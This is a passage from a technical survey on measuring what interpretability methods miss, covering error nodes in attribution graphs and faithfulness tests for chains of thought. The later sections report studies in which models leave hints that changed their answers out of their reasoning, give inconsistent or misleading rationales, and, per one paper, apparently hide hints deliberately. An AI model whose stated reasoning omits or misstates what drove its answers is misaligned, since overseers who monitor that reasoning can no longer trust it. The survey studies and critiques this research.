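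People then group related features by hand, which is slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites an estimate of about two hours for an experienced person to analyse one prompt. Grouping merges several nodes into one, which can change the scores even though the computation is the same. For example, F in the small graph might really be two features, F1 and F2, with only F2 writing to the output. Suppose F1 takes 0.6 of its input from the token and 0.4 from an error node, while F2 takes 0.5 from F1, 0.3 from the token and 0.2 from an error node. The graph's completeness is 0.77 when the two features are separate. Grouping them removes the edge between them, which had counted as explained input, so completeness falls to 0.72. The replacement score is 0.52 either way.

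Grouping features can also create paths that the original graph does not contain. Suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from feature X and 0.1 from feature Y. All of X's input comes from an error node, and all of Y's comes from the token, so the token's influence through these two features is 0.1. Ameisen and colleagues combine features by averaging their inputs, giving more weight to features that receive a larger share of their input from outside the group. X and Y receive all of theirs from outside, so they are weighted equally. The group therefore gets half its input from the token and contributes 0.7 to the output, which makes the token's influence 0.35. More than two-thirds of this comes from a path from the token through X, which is not in the original graph.

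The simplified diagrams that appear in papers leave out even more, since they show only selected groups. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because a score would penalise them for omitting parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as the features for "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt. A high score for the full graph is therefore weak evidence about the diagram that most readers will see.

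### Cancellation and averages

Taking absolute values discards the signs of the edges, so the calculation doesn't account for cancellation. If a node receives +50 from one feature, −48 from another and +2 from an error node, its net input is 4 and half of that comes from the error node, but the calculation attributes only 2% to error. The calculation can also overstate the error. If two error nodes supply +20 and −20 and a feature supplies +10, the errors cancel and the feature accounts for the whole net input, but the calculation attributes 80% to error.

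Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an option. This changes the error's share to about 4% in one example and 67% in the other, neither of which is close to the net effect. Keeping the signs can produce enormous shares when the net input is small. The two features that supply +50 and −48, for example, would have shares of 1,250% and −1,200%. The unsigned calculation keeps every share between 0% and 100%, but it measures how much of the total input to a node, ignoring sign, comes from errors, which may differ from how much the errors changed the result.

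An average over many prompts can also hide failures on some of them. If 200 of 260 prompts scored 0.8 and the other 60 scored 0.1, the average would still be 0.64, even though the method had failed on almost a quarter of the prompts. The scrambled request for malware is an example of such a failure. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so paths from those words break near their start, which lowers the replacement score. The completeness score could still be high, because the later steps from the refusal features to the refusal may consist mostly of labelled features. Safety researchers have most reason to study unusual prompts, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence of how well the method works on those.

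A person may learn nothing from a graph even if it scores well. Shi and colleagues cite the companion study of Haiku, whose researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers described this figure as their own impression and hard to quantify. It is a share of prompts, not of influence, so it can't be compared with a score of 0.61, but it is probably closer to what a user of the method wants to know.

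### Error nodes in earlier circuits

Researchers used error nodes before they built graphs from transcoders. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, with error nodes for whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, and then removed those nodes to see how well the circuit still worked. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited the best performance any circuit could reach. Removing the errors at the outputs of attention and MLP layers did less damage.

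The difference makes sense because an error in the residual stream can distort the output of all the earlier layers at once, while an error at an MLP's output affects only what that layer adds. The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues build have error nodes for MLPs only, so the milder result is the closer comparison. That result is only partly reassuring, because the plain replacement model removes every MLP error at once, and it matched the original model's top choice on only half of the test prompts.

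Removing the errors shows how the model behaves without them, while the replacement score adds up weights in a linear copy of the model that still includes them. Removing errors with a large share of the influence may do no harm, for instance if they had been cancelling each other out.

### Whether the dark matter has structure

Researchers often use "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A graph loses little by leaving this part unlabelled if it is noise. But it may instead consist of concepts that the autoencoder was too small to represent, in which case a larger one should find them and today's error nodes are a temporary problem. Ameisen and colleagues lean towards the second view, attributing the errors partly to CLTs that are too small.

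Engels and colleagues tested whether the errors of open autoencoders are predictable, mainly for two sizes of Gemma 2, and Shi and colleagues summarise the results. For each autoencoder, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the error vector from the activation being reconstructed. On new text, the formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in a typical coordinate of the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar formula predicted the squared length of the error much better, explaining 70–95% of its variance. The activation can therefore be used to predict the size of the error fairly accurately, and often its rough direction.

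Engels and colleagues compared autoencoders of different widths with the same number of active features. As the width grew, the part of the error that the formula predicted shrank, but the part it did not predict stayed about the same. They also trained new autoencoders on each part, which left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the unpredictable part, a small difference. Leaving out either part made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

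Error can be predictable without containing undiscovered concepts. Some autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the size of their activations, which makes them underestimate the strength of features they have correctly identified. If an autoencoder always reconstructs a feature at 90% of its true strength, the missing 10% is easy to predict but contains no new concept. Engels and colleagues propose that the error is a mixture of features the autoencoder hasn't learned, a dense component that no small set of features can capture, and errors the autoencoder introduces. To separate these, they assume that the introduced errors are not linearly predictable. Where that assumption fails, they will overestimate the dense component.

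They also estimated how far extra width could go. For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they fitted the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317),

where d is the number of features. The curve gives an unexplained share of about 0.31 for 16,384 features, 0.25 for eight times as many, and 0.22 for eight times as many again. However large d becomes, the share never falls below 0.186. This floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that they measured, and it applies to one way of training autoencoders, so another method might get below it.

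Gao and colleagues needed a similar constant to fit their own curves. They suggest that activations contain a part with no structure for an autoencoder to learn. As a check, they trained autoencoders on random data and found that adding features hardly reduced the error. The error fell with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. If these are plain power laws, ten times as many features would cut the error by about 9% on random data and about 45% on the GPT-2 small activations. The error from an unstructured part would therefore fall so slowly that it would look much like a constant. But the experiment doesn't show that such a part exists, and Gao and colleagues leave the origin of the constant open.

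These findings all concern autoencoders, and transcoder errors may scale differently. If they scale similarly, larger CLTs will remove some, but perhaps not all, of a graph's error nodes. Larger CLTs may also help least with the graphs that have the most error. Engels and colleagues found that a smaller autoencoder's error on a token predicts a larger one's, so both have trouble with much the same passages.

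The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. In another study that the survey describes, Gurnee and colleagues separated a model's internal vectors for various concepts into two parts: the component most closely tied to the words the model is disposed to output, and the remainder. The first component typically held only 6–7% of a vector's variance. Swapping it between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The study used a proprietary model, and nobody appears to have replicated it. But if the pattern is common, an autoencoder could explain more than 90% of the variance in such a vector and still miss most of what determines the answer.

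## Measuring how much of an answer bypasses the chain of thought

A chain of thought has no error term, so researchers estimate what it leaves out by editing the prompt or the chain and observing how the answer changes.

### Bypass and production

A chain of thought can leave two things unexplained. One is bypass, the prompt's influence on the answer that doesn't pass through the chain of thought. Bypass is possible because the prompt is still in the input when the model answers, so attention can carry information directly from the prompt to the answer. The other is production, the unwritten computation that determines each word of the chain of thought.

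Even if nothing bypasses the chain of thought, the reason the model wrote that chain can remain unexplained. Suppose a user asks whether a contract is valid and mentions hoping that it is. The model writes four sentences arguing that the contract is valid, then answers "valid". Researchers then delete the user's hope from the prompt but keep the four sentences, and the model is just as likely to answer "valid". The hope had no direct influence on the answer, but it may be why the model wrote those four sentences, and a test for bypass can't detect that.

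### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing an effect through an intermediate step, can measure bypass. Suppose a prompt describes a patient with a fever, and the model writes a chain of thought and answers "flu". Researchers delete the fever from the prompt, and the model writes a different chain. They then give the model each prompt with the other prompt's chain. The table shows invented probabilities of the answer "flu" for all four combinations of prompt and chain.

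| | Original text | Changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Changed prompt | 0.75 | 0.20 |

If x and c are the original prompt and its text, and x′ and c′ the changed prompt and its text, then

total effect = P(x, c) − P(x′, c′) = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

direct effect = P(x, c) − P(x′, c) = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15

indirect effect = P(x, c) − P(x, c′) = 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45.

The direct effect measures how much of the answer bypasses the chain of thought, because it comes from changing the prompt while keeping the chain of thought fixed. Here the direct effect is 0.15 out of a total effect of 0.70, or 21%.

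The researchers could also have measured the direct effect with the changed text in place. Deleting the fever from the prompt then lowers the probability from 0.45 to 0.20, a direct effect of 0.25 and a share of 36%. Both this share and the earlier one are correct, and they differ because the prompt and the text supply some of the same information. The original text presumably mentions the fever, so deleting it from the prompt has little effect. The changed text doesn't mention it, so the prompt is the only source. This overlap accounts for the difference of 0.10 between the two direct effects, and it is also why the direct and indirect effects above add up to 0.60 and not 0.70. The first measurement attributes the overlap to the text and the second attributes it to the prompt, so a single percentage means little unless the researchers state which text they held fixed.

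The prompt can also matter more with the original chain of thought in place than with a different one. For example, if the chain of thought ends with "so the second option is correct", the model needs the prompt to identify the second option.

Some evidence suggests that in real models the same information can reach the answer either through the chain of thought or directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identified internal features involved both in writing the chain and in predicting the answer. Intervening on these features had similar effects whether the model wrote a chain first or answered directly.

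Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave open models a hint pointing to an answer the model had not chosen. They measured the hint's direct effect on the answer, which bypasses the chain of thought, and its indirect effect, which passes through it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4B on two of the sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. Which effect was larger also depended on the type of hint. It was generally the direct effect when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, and the indirect effect when black squares marked the right options in worked examples.

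These results don't convert easily into shares of the total effect. Zaman and Srivastava measure the direct and indirect effects from the run without the hint, so the two need not add up to the total. An effect can also be negative, as with the metadata hint, where Qwen-3-32B's chains of thought made the hinted answer less likely. If the direct effect were 0.4, the indirect effect −0.1 and the overlap between them zero, the direct share would be 0.4/0.3, or 133%.

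An indirect effect may also reflect little more than copying, if the model takes its answer from the chain's last sentence.

Suggesting an answer in the prompt seems to make the individual steps of a chain of thought matter less. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), 58% of responses to 100 questions contained at least one step that was consequential for the answer, but only 15% did when the prompt included such a cue.

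### Lanham's four tests

Earlier work mostly edited the chain of thought and left the prompt unchanged. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four such tests, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer. They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. They replaced the whole chain with dots to see whether the extra tokens alone helped. Finally, they had a model reword the chain to check whether the exact phrasing carried information that a reader would miss.

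For the first two tests they calculated an area over the curve, or AOC. The curve shows how often the model gives the same answer as with the full chain, plotted against how much of the chain it received. Suppose a chain has four sentences, and the model gives the same answer 50% of the time with no sentences, 60% with one, 70% with two, 90% with three and 100% with all four. Joining these points with straight lines leaves about 0.26 of the plot above the curve. An AOC of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer.

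| Task | AOC, chain cut short | AOC, mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
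| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. These differences had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, the chain raised accuracy by only about one point, but AQuA was the only task where the answers depended on it more.

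The other two tests found no sign of hidden computation. Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy, and slightly lowered it on some tasks. Reworded chains led to almost the same accuracy as the originals, so the exact phrasing probably carried little information.

Cutting the chain short shows whether the model can reach the same answer without the removed text, but a model that can answer a science question unaided may still take the answer from its chain when it has one. Adding a mistake is a more direct test of whether the model uses the text, because the text is still there but now leads toward a different answer. However, Lanham and colleagues let the model write the rest of the chain after the mistake. If the model corrects the mistake in a later sentence, the answer stays the same even though it depends on the text.

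The researchers also compared models of different sizes by how often their answers stayed the same with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the chain made less difference for larger models and easier problems. They concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may do better with a less capable model.

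### Dependence and accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of sizes with three other families of models. Under certain conditions, they too found that the measure of faithfulness first rises with size and then falls. But part of this pattern came from small models' preference for certain answer choices. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with or without a chain, so it appears to ignore the chain. Once the researchers corrected for such preferences, the small models looked much less unfaithful. Accuracy accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74), so Bentham and colleagues doubt that the score measures faithfulness.

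Lanham's results show a similar relationship. Apart from TruthfulQA, which scores very slightly below MMLU and HellaSwag, the tasks with higher accuracy without a chain never have a higher AOC in the truncation test. Some of this is unavoidable. On ARC Easy, for example, the model was right about 96% of the time both with and without a chain, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions.

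The objection is strongest against treating dependence as faithfulness. If we only want to measure how much the answer depends on the text, we should expect a link with accuracy, because a model that can already answer a question has less need of a chain. But a chain could describe the model's reasoning accurately or misleadingly whether or not the model needs it. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer isn't necessarily unfaithful.

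One way to test whether dependence is only accuracy in disguise is to compare models that are equally accurate. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, provide such a comparison. They corrupt one step of a chain, delete all the steps after it, and measure how much the model's preference for the right answer weakens. The preference is the logit of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one, divided by a constant for each model to make models comparable. The score is then

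NLDD = 100 × (clean preference − corrupted preference) ÷ |clean preference|.

If the preference falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises to 5, the score is −25, meaning the model's preference for the right answer is stronger with the damaged chain.

The researchers tested three models on 100 examples of each of three tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), logical deduction (PrOntoQA) and matching brackets (Dyck-n). The table gives each average score, followed by the step at which corruption did the most damage.

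| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 steps) | 96.7, step 6 | 96.1, step 5 | 61.5, step 6 |
| PrOntoQA (16 steps) | 20.6, step 16 | 84.3, step 16 | −52.5, step 11 |
| Dyck-n (12 steps) | 3.0, step 11 | 9.5, step 11 | 12.5, step 9 |

All three models answered at least 99% of PrOntoQA questions correctly, but their scores ranged from −52.5 to 84.3, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The paper's text swaps DeepSeek's and Llama's scores, but this doesn't change the range.

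Gemma's negative score is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues take it as a sign that Gemma had already worked out the answer and that the chain was a distraction. The corruption itself might also explain the score. Their example changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and a negative word might make a model more likely to answer "False", which is sometimes the right answer. For this to explain the score, the effect would have to be stronger in Gemma than in the other two models.

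It is also unclear how Ye and colleagues obtained a score for Gemma on Dyck-n. They describe keeping only examples with correct final answers, but Gemma's accuracy on that task was 0%.

### Whether the end of a chain matters

Ye and colleagues' main claim is that the influence of a chain's steps peaks 70–85% of the way through and then decays. They call the peak the reasoning horizon and suggest that developers could cut the text after it. The table only partly supports this claim. Only three of the nine peaks fall in that range, and the full set runs from 63% to 100%. On PrOntoQA, two of the three models peak at the last step, so there are no later steps in which influence could decay.

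A small effect from corrupting a late step is also ambiguous. The earlier steps stay intact, so the model may not use late steps, or the earlier steps may already have been enough to produce the answer. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest replacing steps without deleting what follows.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared whether a model had committed to an answer internally with whether the answer had appeared in its text. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before the last layer to show which tokens the model would predict at that stage. They counted the model as committed once the right answer's probability passed 0.3. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the internal measure and the text agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected,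 the internal signal was barely changing while the model continued to write.

Those steps seem to contribute little. Replacing their text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random point.

A model that commits to an answer early may have settled on it by reading the steps it had already written, so early commitment doesn't by itself show bypass. The 61.9% figure also depends on a rough test, which counts the text as having reached the answer once the answer appears anywhere in it. An option that the model only mentions in passing can therefore produce a mismatch.

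Li and colleagues analyzed right and wrong answers separately so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results. They found a moderate negative correlation (−0.42) between agreement and how much the chain of thought improved accuracy, though one planning task accounts for much of it. The text may therefore be least informative about when the model settled on its answer in the tasks where a chain of thought helps most.

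### Patching the model's internal states

A change to the text shows whether the answer changes, but not where in the network the text has its effect. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, investigated this with activation patching, which replaces internal vectors in one run of a model with vectors from another run. They start from a run with a chain of thought. At one layer, they replace the vectors at the chain's tokens with vectors from a run without the chain, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer drops. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the chain. The CoT Mediation Index, or CMI, for that layer is

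CMI = max(0, chain drop − control drop) ÷ (chain drop + control drop).

If patching the chain lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control patch lowers it by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.5. The researchers set the index to zero when both drops are very small, because the ratio would otherwise be mostly noise.

They applied this to 11 models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The average score across layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Larger models did not generally score higher. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, more than twelve times as much as phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. Among the Qwen3 models, the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 0.056 and the 8-billion version 0.001. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, so at least one is probably a copying error.

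These averages over layers don't measure how much of an answer bypasses the chain. The paper defines bypass as 1 minus the index, so the averages would put bypass at 88% or more in every model. But a model can read the chain in a few layers and move the information to other positions, after which patching the chain has no effect. If a 32-layer model had an index of 1 in one layer and 0 in the rest, its average would be 0.03, even if the answer depended completely on the chain. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index at a layer shows only that no influence remains at the chain's positions by that layer.

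The control can also hide dependence on the chain. A random patch may fall on a word in the question that the model needs. If it causes the same drop as patching the chain, the index is zero, even when both drops are large. The index is therefore better for finding layers where the chain clearly matters than for estimating how much of an answer bypasses it.

The researchers also measured the index on other tasks. It was close to zero on nearly all the TruthfulQA questions. On GSM8K, it tended to be higher for problems that need several steps of arithmetic, which fits the idea that models rely more on the chain of thought when they can't solve a problem without it.

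### How much a model can compute without writing it down

Dots now help some models, unlike in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and measured accuracy on problems with a clear intermediate result. None of the models wrote any reasoning.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
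|---|---|---|
| Adding two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Last letter of a name the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition. Brauer and colleagues also cite earlier results in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

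To check whether the dots carried information, they ran pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the stored vectors at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking of tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The first question had therefore influenced the second run's answer through internal vectors at positions where the text was only dots.

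Like any longer input, the dots make the computation wider but not deeper. Brauer and colleagues' measurements fit this. With dots, the intermediate values in the equations appeared in the same order from early to late layers as when the model answered immediately, but over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

The models tested so far can do only a limited amount of computation without writing it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on looking up and adding a series of numbers without a chain of thought. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach 80% accuracy with more than six numbers. In *Omanic* (2026), models answering directly got only about 60% of multi-step questions right even when they could answer every component question separately. These limits vary by model, and newer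 models may exceed them.

Such limits matter for interpreting bypass. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, it is unsurprising that its answer depends only weakly on the text. The text must contribute something when the model needs it to solve the problem, though not necessarily in a form people can read.

### The computation behind each word

Even if nothing bypasses the chain, the model runs a full forward pass to choose each of its tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate an upper limit on how many operations can follow one another between two points that a person can read. Multiplying two numbers counts as one operation in the sequence. Adding up n numbers counts as log₂ n, because a machine can add pairs in parallel, so four numbers take two rounds. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit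 is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the input. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. An input of 1,024 tokens gives 11,522, so a longer input adds very little depth.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a limit of 21,235 operations for Gemma 4 26B A4B and 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, a related model that revises its text over repeated passes. DiffusionGemma's limit falls to 23,571 if people can interpret what it passes from one revision to the next. These limits are useful mainly for comparing designs, because they count elementary arithmetic operations, and one step of reasoning may need thousands of them. Gemma 4 26B A4B couldn't reliably add more than six numbers that it had to look up.

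That assumption changes the result by a factor of about 26, and the calculation can't show whether it is correct. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training. Roughly, text counts as readable if the model was initially pre-trained to produce natural language at that point. Ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning, doesn't disqualify it. The rule makes the limit easier to calculate but doesn't establish that any particular chain of thought is an accurate account of the model's computation.

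Researchers can partly explain how a model produces text by tracing each piece to earlier pieces. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, divides a chain into units and estimates how much each one affects the probability of those that follow. On four reasoning models, its estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. The method can show that a sentence depended on an earlier one, but not what the model computed in between.

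A model may not represent some of the text internally until shortly before writing it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict up to eight upcoming tokens of a chain from the model's internal states, and found little information about them except on tasks with a regular structure. Li and colleagues often found the final answer well before the text stated it. These findings are compatible because a model may compute an answer before it computes the words that lead to it.

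## What a chain of thought leaves out

Unlike an attribution graph, a chain of thought doesn't mark what it leaves out. Researchers therefore test for omissions by adding something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

### The hint test

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A. The researchers choose another option at random, say C, and put a sentence in front of the question: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." They then run the model again. If it still answers A, or moves to D, they set the case aside because the hint did not have its intended effect. If it moves to C, they keep the case and check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason. The result is

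disclosure rate = kept cases in which the text mentions the hint ÷ all kept cases.

Zaman and Srivastava ran this test with Gemma-3-4B on 500 science questions. The professor's opinion moved 292 answers to the hinted option, and 59 of those 292 chains of thought (20%) mentioned the opinion. When a metadata tag supplied the hint instead, 488 answers moved and only 4 chains mentioned the tag.

A rate of 20% means that the chain of thought mentioned one known cause in a fifth of the cases where that cause changed the answer, not that it described 20% of the computation. The model also had to interpret the question, recall facts and compare the options. The test doesn't check whether the chain mentions any of these steps, so a chain that mentioned only the professor would pass.

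Some of the kept cases may not belong in the count. On a larger set of 2,376 questions, marking the hinted option with black squares changed only 69 of Gemma's answers, or 3%. Almost any edit to a prompt can change a close decision, so a few of those answers might have changed without the squares. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the squares would then be accurate, but the test counts it as a failure.

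Deciding whether a chain mentions the hint is also difficult. A word search would count a chain that brings up the professor only to disagree, so researchers often use a second language model as a judge. Zaman and Srivastava read 100 chains themselves and agreed with their judge on 80. But only 36% of the mentions the judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that the researchers found about 16 mentions and the judge about 14, with 5 in common. The judge's overall rate of mentions was therefore close to the researchers' own, but its verdicts on individual chains were unreliable.

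### Rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the basic design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Barez and colleagues describe the experiment, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought gave reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

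In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often reasoning models mention hints in their chains of thought. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Hints in such studies include a user's or expert's opinion, XML metadata, a visual mark on one option, and worked examples that all have the same answer.

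Chua and Evans found a disclosure rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning. This suggests that such training increases disclosure. But R1's rate was 39% in another study, so the rate depends on the hints and the scoring method as well as the model.

How much a model appears to leave out also depends on which text researchers read. A reasoning model's answer to the user may contain its own explanation, separate from the thinking that comes before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither text. By subtraction, the models acknowledged the hint in their thinking in about 88% of cases and in their answers in about 33%.

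Some newer models also rarely mentioned hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials overall, and GPT-5.2 did so in 2%. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the overall rate by only 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

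Mehta's rate is not comparable with the others, because it includes trials in which the model didn't follow the hint.

| Study | Model | Cases counted | Hint mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | hint changed the answer | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | hint changed the answer | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | hint changed the answer | 59% |
| *Why Models Know But Don't Say* | 12 open-weight models | hint influenced the answer | 88% (thinking only) |
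| Mehta | 11 models | all trials | 20.7% |

According to Mehta's published counts, the text left out the hint in 3,008 trials of the main experiment, but the model chose the hinted answer in only 382 of these (13%). In most of the others it answered correctly, so the hint may have had no influence to disclose.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. They said yes in 99.4% of the standard trials, which Mehta takes as evidence that they had deliberately left the hints out. But the follow-up question mentions hints, and a model can look back at the prompt to answer it. The 99.4% figure also conflicts with the paper's count of 317 trials where the model followed the hint, didn't mention it and denied it in the follow-up. The reported rates allow only about 33 denials. Perhaps the 317 include models that acknowledged seeing the hint but denied that it had influenced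 them.

The scoring adds more uncertainty because Mehta searched for keywords such as "hint", "notice" and "note that", the last of which is common in ordinary reasoning. When Mehta told models to look for hints, they appeared to report hints in 68% of the trials that contained none. If Mehta used the same keywords to get that figure, it may include trials in which the model correctly wrote something like "I notice no hints".

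### Unfaithful chains without a planted hint

A hint test shows how a model handles planted hints, which are rare in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for inconsistent answers to plain factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times.

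The researchers flagged a pair when the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and its errors followed its general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for thinking.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the locations of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It got the reversed question wrong in 126 of 200 attempts. Each chain of thought looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to see that the model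 didn't apply either argument consistently.

Many of the failures may occur because the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. In a typical model, about half of the flagged pairs involved changed facts and no change of argument. For example, a model might give a film two different release dates. But differences in recall can't explain a further 18% of pairs, in which the model cited the same facts and argued differently. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's internal state partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the chain began.

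The lowest rates may reflect flawed questions. The researchers estimate that about 2% of their pairs, or around 97, are still ambiguous, and DeepSeek-R1 failed on only about 18. The ambiguous pairs are too few to account for a rate of 13%.

In a separate experiment on 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, the researchers looked for correct answers that rested on an illogical step. On one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every exponent n for which a certain equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the text contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it labelled the step invalid.

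### Omission, misstatement and idle text

These experiments find different faults. An omission leaves out something that affected the answer, although everything in the text may be true. A misstatement gives a false account, for example by reporting an examination that didn't take place or a reason the model didn't act on. Idle text may be sensible but plays no part in producing the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains √144 = 12 with the step "144 = 12 × 12" and still answers 12 after researchers delete that step.

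A chain can have more than one of these faults, and no single test finds them all. The hint test checks for only one omission. Reversed questions reveal some misstatements, but only if the model is inconsistent. Deleting or corrupting the text can show that it doesn't affect the answer, but text that does affect it can still misdescribe why the model wrote that text.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for naturally occurring cases. Some chains of thought give an incorrect cause for the model's decision. Others contain nothing false but omit an important part of the decision, so a reader can't use them to predict what the model will do.

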